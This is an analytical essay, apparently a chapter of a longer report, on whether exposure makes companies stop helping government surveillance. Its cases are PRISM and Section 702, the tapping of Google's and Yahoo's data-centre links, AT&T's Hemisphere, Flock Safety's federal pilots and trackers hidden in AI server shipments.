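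In August 2026, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the GAO to investigate the Department of Transportation over passengers' privacy, according to *Lawmakers seek probe after airlines’ passenger records allegedly shared with federal agencies* (Mion, 2026).

### Why JetBlue moved faster than ARC

JetBlue took weeks to withdraw, while ARC took at least five months from the June disclosures. JetBlue's passengers knew whom to blame and complained to the airline directly. Most of them had probably never heard of ARC, and they could not avoid it by choosing another airline, since it handled bookings for hundreds. The pressure on ARC therefore had to come through reporters and members of Congress, who eventually turned to the airlines that owned it. (Flock Safety, which makes number-plate cameras, also paused some work with federal agencies in 2025 after publicity.)

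Neither company said it feared losing customers. JetBlue admitted it had broken a promise to its passengers, and ARC described a change of business priorities. JetBlue's reason is easier to believe because it was embarrassing and the airline already faced lawsuits over it. The broken promise also means the outcry was about more than government access to data. An airline whose privacy policy openly allowed such transfers might have lost less from exposure, though it might also have attracted complaints sooner.

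The government got the test data it wanted in 2004 by compelling its disclosure rather than buying it. After ARC withdrew, agencies could still demand an individual's records from an airline, but they usually needed a name for the subpoena. That made subpoenas a poor substitute for searching billions of tickets by credit card number, which could identify someone whose name the agencies did not know. ARC said the searches had "likely" helped to stop serious crimes but gave no figures, so there is little basis for estimating what the agencies lost.

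## Internet companies after the Snowden disclosures of 2013

In June 2013 *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* revealed the PRISM programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents named nine suppliers: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple. The law required these companies to supply data, whereas ARC was legally free to stop selling ticket records at any time.

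The companies kept supplying data when legally compelled, and the number of people the government targeted grew. Officials said voluntary help declined, though they gave little detail. Several companies went to court for permission to publish more about what they supplied, and many encrypted data that the agencies had been able to read. In October 2013 the *Post* reported that the NSA had also been copying data from Google and Yahoo without their knowledge, which provoked a much angrier response than PRISM had.

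### How PRISM works

PRISM relies on Section 702, the part of FISA that Congress added in 2008. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court certifications describing the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. The Director's office reports in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. The court reviews these subjects and the agencies' rules but does not approve individual targets.

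The government sends each company a directive, a written order to help with the collection. Analysts then pick a foreigner who they reasonably believe is abroad, record why that person is likely to have useful intelligence, and choose a "selector" such as an email address. According to a July 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, the FBI passes the selector to the company for the NSA, and the company must hand over messages sent to or from that selector. The NSA receives all of the messages, and the CIA and FBI receive a selection. If an American writes to a target, the agencies get that message too.

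PRISM is one use of Section 702. The government can also use it to make phone companies and internet providers give it access to the internet's "backbone", the main cables that carry traffic between networks (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026).

One of Snowden's slides said that the NSA collected data directly from the companies' servers. The companies denied giving the agency direct access, and the oversight board's description supports them. But the companies knew they were supplying data, even though the programme was secret from the public. The NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, told the board in March 2014 that the collection was compulsory and that the companies were aware of it, although PRISM was the government's internal name for it.

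A company can challenge a directive before the FISA court. Yahoo challenged the orders it received under a temporary 2007 law that preceded Section 702, and lost in 2008 after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Hardly anyone outside the government knew about the orders when Yahoo resisted them, so publicity cannot have been its only reason. The 2008 law gives companies legal immunity for obeying a directive, which removes the risk that had most worried the telephone companies.

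### What officials asked Barton Gellman to leave out

Barton Gellman, who reported on PRISM for the *Post*, later told a conference at the Cato Institute that the government had most wanted him to remove the names of the nine companies. According to his account, quoted by Softpedia, officials had argued, roughly, that "we will lose cooperation from companies if you expose them in this way".

Gellman replied that this was why the paper was including the names. He said he did not want the government to lose cooperation. But if the feared harm was that the public would dislike what the companies and the government were doing and the companies would lose business or reputation, he thought journalists ought to promote that kind of accountability. The lawyer for the Church Committee had given much the same answer about the telegraph companies in 1975.

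This prediction is odd because the companies could not lawfully refuse. Bill Keller had pointed out the same difficulty when officials made the prediction about SWIFT. Officials may have been worried about other kinds of help. A week after the PRISM story, Bloomberg News reported that thousands of companies voluntarily exchanged information with the intelligence agencies, and that Microsoft told them about flaws in its software before releasing fixes. Officials may also have expected the companies to contest more directives or carry them out more slowly. Gellman's summary is too brief to show which explanation is right, and he was the journalist who turned the request down.

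At the same conference, Gellman said that naming the companies had led them to start fighting the surveillance and demanding more openness, which he thought they previously had little incentive to do. Yahoo's secret lawsuit is an exception, but in general he seems to have been right. His evidence also partly supports the officials, since a company that starts fighting the government is cooperating less.

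### Compelled supply

The government has published a yearly estimate of the number of Section 702 targets since 2014, beginning with the total for 2013. The table's figures come from ODNI's annual reports, including totals that FedScoop, HSToday, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (2019) and Fortune (2021) reported at the time.

| Year | Estimated targets | Change on previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
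| 2013 | 89,138 | |
| 2014 | 92,707 | +4% |
| 2015 | 94,368 | +2% |
| 2016 | 106,469 | +13% |
| 2017 | 129,080 | +21% |
| 2018 | 164,770 | +28% |
| 2019 | 204,968 | +24% |
| 2020 | 202,723 | −1% |
| 2021 | 232,432 | +15% |
| 2022 | 246,073 | +6% |
| 2023 | 268,590 | +9% |
| 2024 | 291,824 | +9% |
| 2025 | 349,823 | +20% |

The total almost quadrupled in twelve years. Mass refusal is very unlikely, because agencies would have had little reason to keep adding targets if the companies had stopped delivering. But the figures reflect the government's demand as well as the companies' compliance. ODNI attributes the yearly changes to factors such as world events, intelligence priorities and the technology that targets use, and thinks the pandemic contributed to the small fall in 2020.

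The count also does not measure how much data each target yields. A target who moves to an encrypted service still counts as one, even if the company can no longer read the messages it hands over. A target may be a person, a group or a foreign power, and the agencies count every selector, such as an email address, as a separate target unless they know that the same target uses several. Someone with three email addresses might therefore be counted three times.

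The numbers grew slowly in the two years after the leak, which might be a sign of some damage. This can't be checked, because the government published no figures for the years before 2013, and the 2013 total combines five months before the leak with seven months after it.

The government claims that Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). The law was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Collection continues because a clause keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire (quoted in Laperruque, *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*, 2026). The court had renewed the certifications in March, so the agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems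 Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

Companies gave some idea of what they might do without a clear legal duty in April 2026, when the law was days from expiring. Some communications carriers privately warned the administration that they would stop collecting data on the day it lapsed. They feared liability and wanted explicit legal assurances, according to *US intel officials scramble to keep surveillance law running* (Grayer, Perez and Lyngaas, 2026). PRISM had been public for nearly thirteen years by then, and the report does not link the warning to customers or publicity. The warning closely resembles what some telephone companies did when a surveillance law lapsed in 2008.

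Congress passed short extensions and then let the law expire in June. KIOS reported that companies still had to comply or risk a fine of $250,000 a day. Some lawmakers worried that a company might go to court and stop supplying data in the meantime. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants tighter limits on the surveillance, expected any such case to be short because the FISA court has 30 days to decide it. The Brennan Center also points out that in 2008 the court settled the effect of clauses that keep companies' obligations in force after a surveillance law expires.

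In November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which cites The Intercept. He still wanted Congress to renew the law soon, so that internet companies would not refuse to comply. This resembles the argument that exposure makes firms stop cooperating, but with legal uncertainty as the cause. It is fairly plausible given the carriers' warning, though the companies kept supplying data for five months after the lapse.

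The House of Representatives passed a renewal in April, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects the next Congress to pass a very different law if this one does not act. The main dispute is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans, not whether companies should have to supply the messages.

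### Voluntary help

American companies held much of the data that British agencies wanted but doubted that British law could compel them to provide it, so the agencies relied heavily on voluntary help. After the leaks, British officials complained that this help was harder to get. Their complaints are the best evidence for the prediction Gellman heard, but the effect of the leaks is hard to separate from that of an older dispute about whose law applied.

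The case that drew the most attention was the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby by two men in a London street on 22 May 2013. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found in a November 2014 report that one of the killers, Michael Adebowale, had told an extremist abroad in December 2012 that he wanted to kill a soldier. They communicated through an American company's service, and the British agencies learned of the exchange only after the attack. The committee thought that MI5, the domestic security service, might well have prevented the murder if it had known. The report did not name the company, but newspapers identified it as Facebook.

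The leaks cannot have caused these events, because Adebowale wrote his messages about six months before the first Snowden story and Rigby died two weeks before it. Nobody at the company had noticed the exchange, so the company was not withholding it from the agencies.

The committee's wider complaint, which is more relevant, was that the agencies had great difficulty getting the content of messages from American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, which did not consider themselves bound by British warrants. The companies had a legal reason for this, since American law generally forbade them to give message content to a foreign government except in emergencies. That was already true before 2013, although a company under public suspicion would have had less reason to look for ways around the law.

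In July 2014 Parliament passed an emergency law stating that British warrants applied to companies abroad. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, studied the law's effects for his June 2015 report, *A Question of Trust*, and travelled to California to meet the companies. Many of them still treated their help as voluntary and were uncomfortable about it. They wanted governments to agree on a legal framework so that companies would not have to decide which requests to answer.

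Intelligence officials put more of the blame on Snowden. Sir John Sawers, the recently retired head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said in January 2015 that informal cooperation with technology companies had worked well and that the disclosures had broken it. Two months earlier, Robert Hannigan, the new head of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had accused some of the companies of being in denial about how terrorists used their services.

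Sawers was in a good position to know, but he named no company and gave no figures. The government was also seeking wider surveillance powers at the time, and describing voluntary help as unreliable supported its case. His claim is probably right about informal help, and it fits what the American companies were saying in public. A firm that tells its customers it supplies data only when the law requires it cannot easily make exceptions for a foreign agency's informal requests.

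In 2019 Britain and the United States signed an agreement that removed much of the need for such help by allowing British authorities to send orders directly to American companies. It took effect in October 2022. Like the telephone company that asked for a court order in 2006, the internet companies got a firmer legal basis for supplying data, but the process took much longer, and British agencies had to work without that basis for years.

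### Lawsuits and transparency reports

The companies' best-known lawsuits were about what they could tell the public. In June 2013 Google and Microsoft asked the FISA court for permission to publish the number of national security demands they received, and Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn later joined them. The companies said press reports had exaggerated their role and that government secrecy kept them from correcting the record.

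On 27 January 2014 the Justice Department settled with all five companies. A company could now publish figures for each type of demand separately, in bands of 1,000, or for all national security demands combined, in bands of 250. Figures on FISA orders had to be at least six months old, and a company had to wait two years before reporting the first order for a new kind of service.

The companies published their first figures within a week. For the first half of 2013, Yahoo reported FISA demands for the content of at least 30,000 accounts, Microsoft at least 15,000, Google at least 9,000 and Facebook at least 5,000. These were tiny shares of their users, and the companies were evidently glad to say so. After the Snowden disclosures, they wanted to reveal more because customers were imagining something worse than the truth. The cooperation argument depends on the opposite assumption, that a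 company wants silence.

Regular transparency reports were only partly a result of the leaks. Google had published figures on government requests since 2010, and Microsoft issued its first report in March 2013. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple started later in 2013, when they had an obvious reason to reassure people. Twitter rejected the settlement's terms and sued in October 2014 for the right to publish more precise numbers. It lost on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

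A few companies also challenged the collection itself. In 2014 one refused to carry out what it regarded as an expansion of Section 702 surveillance, and the FISA court ordered it to comply. *The New York Times* reported the case in 2017, when the government released a censored version of the ruling. In 2022 another unnamed company persuaded the court that it was not the kind of provider the law covered, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the law's definition of a provider. According to ODNI, it now covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants.

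The company that won in court could stay out of the programme only until Congress closed the gap and gave the government the power to bring it in. Compulsion limits the damage that exposure can do in this way. The first of these challenges came soon after the leaks and may have been partly prompted by them, but Yahoo had brought a similar case in 2007, and the public does not know why either company objected.

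### How much encryption was due to the leaks

Encryption may have hindered the agencies more than any of the lawsuits did. In September 2014 Apple changed its iPhone software so that the company itself could no longer unlock a passcode-protected phone. WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014, finished introducing end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users in April 2016. This encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. According to Mozilla's data on its Firefox browser, the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from under a third in 2014 to more than half by early 2017.

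Encryption does not release a company from a directive, but it reduces what the company can supply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that a provider cannot hand over readable messages if it cannot decrypt them, although it may still have account details and connection records. It can also supply photos or backups if it holds the keys. When a grand jury demanded a user's data from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the dates the account was created and last connected. That was a criminal case, but a directive would face the same limit.

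James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, offered the only well-known estimate of the leaks' effect. In April 2016 he told journalists that Snowden had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years, and he attributed the figure to the NSA. As he explained it, the agency had forecast in 2013 how far encryption would spread in the following seven years, and companies had reached that point in three. (That would put the change about four years ahead of schedule, so his "seven years" seems to overstate his own evidence.)

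The NSA did not publish the forecast, so its quality is hard to judge. Even an accurate count of encrypted traffic would not show why the forecast was wrong, because companies had other reasons to encrypt. They wanted to protect against criminals and foreign governments, and to compete with rivals that advertised better privacy. Apple's iMessage had used end-to-end encryption since 2011, and Google had made encryption the default for Gmail in 2010.

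The timing of particular decisions is better evidence. The *Post* reported in September 2013 that Google was hurrying to encrypt traffic between its data centres. Google had approved the project in 2012, before PRISM became public, and sped it up in June 2013 because of the controversy, so exposure hastened a change that was already planned. Other decisions look more like direct responses. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, declared that pervasive monitoring was an attack and that engineers should design protocols to resist it.

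Clapper was probably right that the leaks mattered a great deal, though nobody can reliably measure how much. This part of the evidence fits the officials' prediction to Gellman quite well, except that they spoke of losing cooperation, and some of what they lost was data that companies could no longer read. Legal compulsion under Section 702 could not recover that data.

### The tapping of Google's and Yahoo's private links

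On 30 October 2013 the *Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ had secretly tapped the links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Both companies stored copies of users' data in several countries and moved them over private fibre-optic cables, mostly without encryption. A sketch in the documents showed the point where Google removed its encryption, with a smiley face beside it. According to one document, the NSA had sent more than 181 million new records from these links to its headquarters in the previous 30 days.

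Neither Google nor Yahoo had agreed to this collection or, as far as anyone knows, suspected it. The agencies collected the data outside the United States, where they did not need a directive under Section 702. The documents mentioned that an unnamed telecommunications provider, which apparently knew about the arrangement, gave them access to a cable or switch. The cooperation argument therefore applies to that provider, but its later conduct is unknown because nobody has officially named it.

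Google and Yahoo had answered the PRISM story with careful statements about the law, denying that they gave the government direct access and stressing that they reviewed every demand. The tapping story produced open anger, particularly at Google. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was outraged, and two of its security engineers cursed the NSA in public posts. One of them added that Google had encrypted the traffic shown in the slides.

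Yahoo had more to do, and less than three weeks after the story its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, promised to encrypt all traffic between its data centres by the end of March 2014. The company met the deadline. In December 2013 Microsoft announced similar work and compared government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for highly skilled, determined hackers. Five days later eight large companies, including Google, Yahoo and Apple, published an open letter calling for limits on surveillance.

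The difference makes sense, because a company that receives a directive can read it, challenge it and tell customers that the law left no choice. It can do none of this when an agency taps its cables, and its security staff have failed at their job. The only practical response is to keep the agency out. The reactions do not divide neatly into lawsuits over PRISM and encryption over the tapping, though, because Google had already sped up its encryption project in June. By October the companies had also endured nearly five months of bad publicity, which probably made them angrier about the tapping.

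By tapping both companies' cables, the government took a risk that it did not take with PRISM. It could already lawfully demand the accounts of foreign targets from them. The tapping gave the companies reason to treat the government as an attacker, and some of their resentment may well have affected dealings in which it needed their goodwill.

### Whether the partnership frayed

Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) that large technology companies had become a real constraint on government surveillance by insisting on proper procedure, going to court, designing products that limited what they could hand over, and lobbying for changes in the law. There are good examples of each from after 2013.

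Evidence of friendly contact between internet companies and the government is also easy to find, but some of it predates the leaks. In 2014 Al Jazeera America published cordial emails from 2011 and 2012 between the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, and Google's Eric Schmidt and Sergey Brin about a group that discussed threats to computer security. A more relevant example is a January 2016 meeting in San Jose, where the heads of the NSA and the FBI, with Clapper and other officials, met technology executives, including Apple's Tim Cook, to discuss how terrorists used the internet. The companies were willing to talk, but within weeks Apple was fighting an FBI demand to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone.

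Such contact is compatible with Rozenshtein's argument. Executives want the government's help against foreign hackers, as Google did in 2010, and can accept it while refusing to weaken their products. A meeting is weak evidence of whether a company hands over anything it could lawfully withhold.

Yahoo's conduct fits poorly with the idea that the named companies became reliably resistant. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming emails for information that American intelligence officials wanted. According to former employees, Mayer and the company's top lawyer had decided to comply without a court fight. Yahoo's security team found the software and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the security chief who had overseen the encryption of Yahoo's data centres, resigned when he learned that Mayer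 had approved it. Yahoo called the report misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems, but did not clearly deny that it had existed in 2015.

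## Phone records and number-plate cameras supplied to police

In September 2013, three months after the PRISM stories, *The New York Times* revealed that the White House was paying AT&T to search decades of phone records for American police. AT&T kept providing the service, which was still running under another name nine years later. In August 2025, a Denver television station revealed that the camera company Flock Safety had let US border agents search its network. Flock suspended the arrangement within days. No law required either company to offer its service, so legal compulsion does not explain their different responses.

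### How Hemisphere worked

AT&T's Hemisphere service searched records of who had called whom, when, for how long and sometimes from where. The records went back to 1987 and AT&T added about four billion a day, according to Senator Wyden's letter to the Attorney General (Wyden, 2023). EPIC's *Data Analytical Services (DAS) Program* (2023) points out that the records covered anyone whose call passed through an AT&T switch, not just AT&T's own customers. A search could return records of calls made only an hour earlier.

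AT&T's staff could also work out which other numbers a suspect was using and supply the call records of everyone the suspect had been in touch with. Each request needed a subpoena, which could be an administrative one like those the Treasury sent to SWIFT, though California and Texas required a court order. A subpoena can force a phone company to hand over records it holds, but not normally to keep them for decades or assign staff to look for patterns in them, which AT&T did voluntarily, for money.

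The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy provided the money through grants to regional anti-drug task forces. In 2013 the grants paid the salaries of four AT&T employees who worked in the task forces' offices, two in Atlanta and one each in Houston and Los Angeles. Wyden wrote that if a federal agency had paid AT&T directly, the Justice Department would have had to do a privacy review and publish its findings.

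Official guidance told officers to keep Hemisphere out of case reports and court papers, and to describe what they learned from it as "information obtained from an AT&T subpoena". This wording hid the database but named the company, so it is very unlikely that it was meant to spare AT&T embarrassment. The airlines' ticket clearing house, by contrast, told agencies not to reveal that it was their source.

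### Hemisphere after 2013

The programme became public through an activist's records request, which a local police agency apparently answered with a set of slides. The White House office stopped funding the programme the same year. A paper the office gave Wyden in October 2022 shows that some task forces contracted directly with AT&T after the funding stopped, and that the service was called Data Analytical Services. White House funding resumed in 2017 at $300,000 a year, rose to $485,000 in 2019 and was $270,000 in 2022.

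The exposure probably caused some of the gap in funding, but the grants had already fallen from $1.45 million in 2010 to $500,000 in 2012, while the programme was secret. The paper gives no months, so the funding may have stopped before the *Times* published its story. It also leaves out whatever the task forces themselves paid AT&T. By late 2022 a single analyst in Atlanta handled all the requests, which suggests that the service had shrunk.

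There is no sign that AT&T asked to leave. The government did hesitate, but this interrupted the service only briefly, if at all. Wyden counts 2021 as a second pause in funding, for example, but money left over from 2020 paid for the service that year.

In late 2022, officials at the Houston task force, which held the contract, told Wyden's staff that the service was operating and that searches did not have to concern drugs, although the White House paper described it as strictly limited to drug investigations. Wyden still wrote about the programme as current in November 2023. By then he had spent a year asking for the release of dozens of pages about it that the Justice Department had marked "Law Enforcement Sensitive". There seems to be no later public evidence of whether the programme continues.

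### Flock's network and its federal pilots

Flock's cameras photograph passing cars, and its software records each car's number plate, make, model and colour so that police can look up where the car has been. The company had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026). Each customer owns its data and chooses whom to share it with. Wyden (2025) wrote to Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, that 75% of its police customers had joined a national lookup tool. Members could search one another's cameras only if they opened their own to the other members.

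Wyden thought so many had joined partly because Flock had assured them it gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) no access. But Flock had let two DHS agencies, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), try the system in what it called pilots. Flock told Wyden's office that it had misinformed customers because of an "internal miscommunication". Illinois officials said Flock's leaders had not known about the CBP pilot.

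Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) lists the company's federal pilots:

| Agency | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | July 2021 | July 2023 |
| National Park Service, Tennessee | September 2021 | December 2024 |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, Louisville | August 2022 | May 2025 |
| The same bureau, Nashville | February 2023 | June 2025 |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service | January 2025 | April 2025 |
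| HSI | 3 March 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| CBP | 9 May 2025 | 24 August 2025 |

Flock's first embarrassment, which did not involve the pilots, came in May 2025, when 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were searching the network for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In August the Denver station 9NEWS found through a records request that police in Loveland, Colorado, were sharing access with the Border Patrol, part of CBP. Flock said in 9NEWS's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol* that the Border Patrol was not a customer and had no direct access to the network.

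The station soon reported that the Border Patrol had its own Flock account under an undisclosed pilot, and Flock acknowledged it. Data from three police departments showed that CBP had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One department said it had not realised it was sharing with CBP.

On 25 August the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that an audit had found CBP using Illinois data. The Record's *License-plate reader company pauses work with federal agencies after backlash* notes that this broke state law. The same day, Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, admitted that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate and said the company had paused all federal pilots the week before.

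According to Flock's dates, only the CBP pilot was still running at the time of the pause. Flock's list may be incomplete, since its officials told Wyden's staff that the Secret Service had also had access. CBP had made about 200 searches in three and a half months and HSI about 175 in two months, so the immediate loss to the government was small.

### What happened after the pause

In August 2025 Flock removed federal agencies from its state and national lookup tools, so they could search a police department's cameras only if that department agreed. But ICE could still ask a local officer to search on its behalf. 404 Media found that officers of Florida's wildlife commission had run searches labelled as ICE immigration cases as late as January 2026, each across more than 5,000 Flock networks.

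Flock did not give up federal customers either. A two-year contract with the National Park Service began on 25 September 2025, a month after the pause. *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced a new relationship with federal law enforcement in March 2026. Langley argued that if Flock refused such work, companies with fewer safeguards would take it. Police departments would be invisible to federal agencies by default and would have to approve each agency's request for access.

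Langley said that Flock Safety had no contracts with ICE or other DHS agencies, but that it could not discuss some law enforcement contracts publicly. In January 2026, Flock had denied on its website that it worked with any part of DHS. In the October version of the same page, it denied only working with ICE. The change does not show that Flock has resumed work with the border agency, but because some contracts are secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether the withdrawal has lasted.

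Meanwhile, Flock was losing local customers. NPR counted at least 30 localities that had cancelled contracts or switched off cameras between the start of 2025 and February 2026, many of them in the last three months. Cancellations then accelerated, and TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 90 in August 2026 alone. Counts vary with the definition of a cancellation. Florida also ordered the cameras off its state highways that summer.

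Police1's *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse* reports that Flock later laid off 28% of its staff, citing slower growth. In August 2026, Flock had recommended that customers keep plate data for seven days instead of 30. Shorter retention could reduce the government's access to plate data more than the end of the CBP pilot did, because a search cannot find a car in records that a police department has deleted.

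The secret pilots caused only part of this. Many residents objected to how local police used the cameras, and to the Trump administration's immigration crackdown in general. Some cities had unrelated reasons. Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* reports that Oberlin, Ohio, blamed a price increase. Other cities stayed on stricter terms. Cleveland renewed its contract but let only its own police search its data, according to UA.News' *At least 10 US government and police agencies restrict Flock*.

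### Why Flock stopped and AT&T did not

It made commercial sense for Flock to drop CBP to keep its local police customers, because it had much more to lose if they left. According to Jacobs, in *A number of US cities are pulling the plug on Flock*, the company reported annual recurring revenue of more than $300 million, most of which presumably came from local police. The federal agencies in its pilots had not yet bought anything. Local departments also owned the data, so if enough of them stopped sharing it, Flock would have had little to offer federal agencies.

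The police who paid for Hemisphere did not object to it, and most of the telephone users whose records AT&T searched had no say in the contract. It seems more likely that AT&T continued because doing so did it little harm than because of the money. The largest annual White House grant was $1.45 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, and AT&T had already come through the much larger scandal over the NSA's warrantless programme with legal immunity.

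AT&T's customers also had little to gain by leaving, because they would still appear in Hemisphere whenever one of their calls passed through an AT&T switch. Flock's customers could remove their cameras by a council vote or buy from a competitor. Diaz (2026) reports in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* that some cities did switch, though privacy experts thought the alternatives were no better. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union found that new Flock contract terms made it harder for customers to leave, so the company evidently took the threat of losing them seriously.

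Most of the known cancellations came after the pause, so Flock was reacting more to the risk of losing customers than to actual losses. Officials who make the cooperation argument usually have this kind of anticipation in mind. Because a company can react before customers leave, counting the customers who left can understate the pressure on it.

State law probably hastened the pause. Illinois had forbidden the use of plate data for immigration investigations, and its officials were about to announce a violation. But Flock paused its federal pilots across the whole country, which Illinois law did not require. The CBP story, the Illinois audit and complaints from police departments all came within a few days, so nobody outside the company can say which mattered most. State law threatened Hemisphere much less, because AT&T could comply with the rules in California and Texas by checking for a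 court order before it ran a search.

Flock held public attention for much longer than Hemisphere did. Hemisphere became public in the middle of the Snowden disclosures and then came up only occasionally, notably when Wyden wrote his letter ten years later. Flock's cameras stand beside local roads, where residents can see them and campaign against them. A year after the pause, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the highest level of backlash yet. This lasting attention probably explains why Flock kept adding restrictions, though it cannot explain why the company paused the pilots within days.

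Flock had also given its customers a false assurance, much as JetBlue had broken its own privacy policy. Police departments learned of the border agency's searches and the false assurance at the same time, which gave them reason to doubt whatever else Flock told them about their data. Many would have objected to the searches even without the false assurance. If Flock had asked each department for permission before the pilot began, some would have refused, and there would have been much less to expose.

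## Trackers hidden in AI chip shipments, 2025

Reuters reported on 13 August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers who were diverting advanced chips to China. American export rules have restricted the sale of these chips there since 2022. AT&T and Flock both knew that they were helping the police, but at the time of the report it was unclear whether the servers' manufacturers had known about the trackers.

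The case is weak evidence on whether exposure makes firms stop helping, because nobody has shown that any firm was helping. No manufacturer appears to have turned against the government over the trackers. Fifteen months later Nvidia, which made the chips in many of the servers, said it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. Pressure from Congress and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive explain that decision better than the Reuters story does.

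### What Reuters learned

Two people with direct knowledge of the tactic told Reuters that it was used only on selected shipments already under investigation, and that the trackers could help build cases against people who profit from breaking the export rules (*Uncle Sam is Watching*, Maritime Professional, 2025). Five other people, who worked in the AI server supply chain, knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, two American companies that build servers with Nvidia and AMD chips.

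The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. A third had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone.

The sources said that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, was typically involved, and that Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI might take part. The last two declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Decoder reported in *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* that the government had not officially confirmed the practice.

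The supply-chain sources did not know who installed the trackers or where along the route. Reuters could not establish when agents began using them in chip investigations or how often they had done so.

The tactic was decades old. In 1985, according to a later court decision, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Export agents still sometimes get a warrant, which makes the tracker's data easier to use in a criminal trial, but at other times they rely on administrative approval.

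### Whether the manufacturers knew

Reuters asked all four companies about the trackers. Nvidia declined to comment at first, but a later version of the story, published by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), includes a denial.

| Company | Product | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | Servers | It was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments |
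| Super Micro | Servers | It does not disclose its security practices, and it would not comment on tracking by the authorities |
| Nvidia | Chips | "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" |
| AMD | Chips | No answer |

None of these replies settles the question. Dell denied knowing of an "initiative", but an employee might still have heard about a single suspicious order. Nvidia's denial covers only what Nvidia does to its own products, not what a federal agent might put in a box of servers that another company built.

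One of Reuters' sources said that agents may tell a company about a tracker if it is not a subject of the investigation, and that the company may consent. Agents can also install one without the company's knowledge. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, thought the two equally likely, which suggests that outsiders do not know which happened. Trackers inside the servers do not necessarily mean that a factory helped, since agents who can intercept a crate can presumably open the servers in it.

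So the trackers may have been kept secret from Dell. If Dell did not know about a tracker, it had no cooperation to withdraw, just as Google had none when the NSA tapped the links between its data centres. If Dell agreed to a tracker in a suspicious order, it was cooperating voluntarily and could refuse the next request.

The companies responded much more mildly than Google did in 2013. Agents had put trackers in shipments they suspected smugglers would divert, which is easier for a company to accept than the copying of its customers' messages. BIS also decides on export licences, so a chip or server company has a strong reason not to quarrel with it in public.

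### Smugglers who were already looking

Some smugglers knew about the trackers before the public did. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for trackers. In early August 2025, about a week before Reuters published its story, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a California company called ALX Solutions. An affidavit in the case quotes a message telling Yang to check a set of servers and "pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it".

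These smugglers needed no warning from the press, although the story may have alerted less careful ones.

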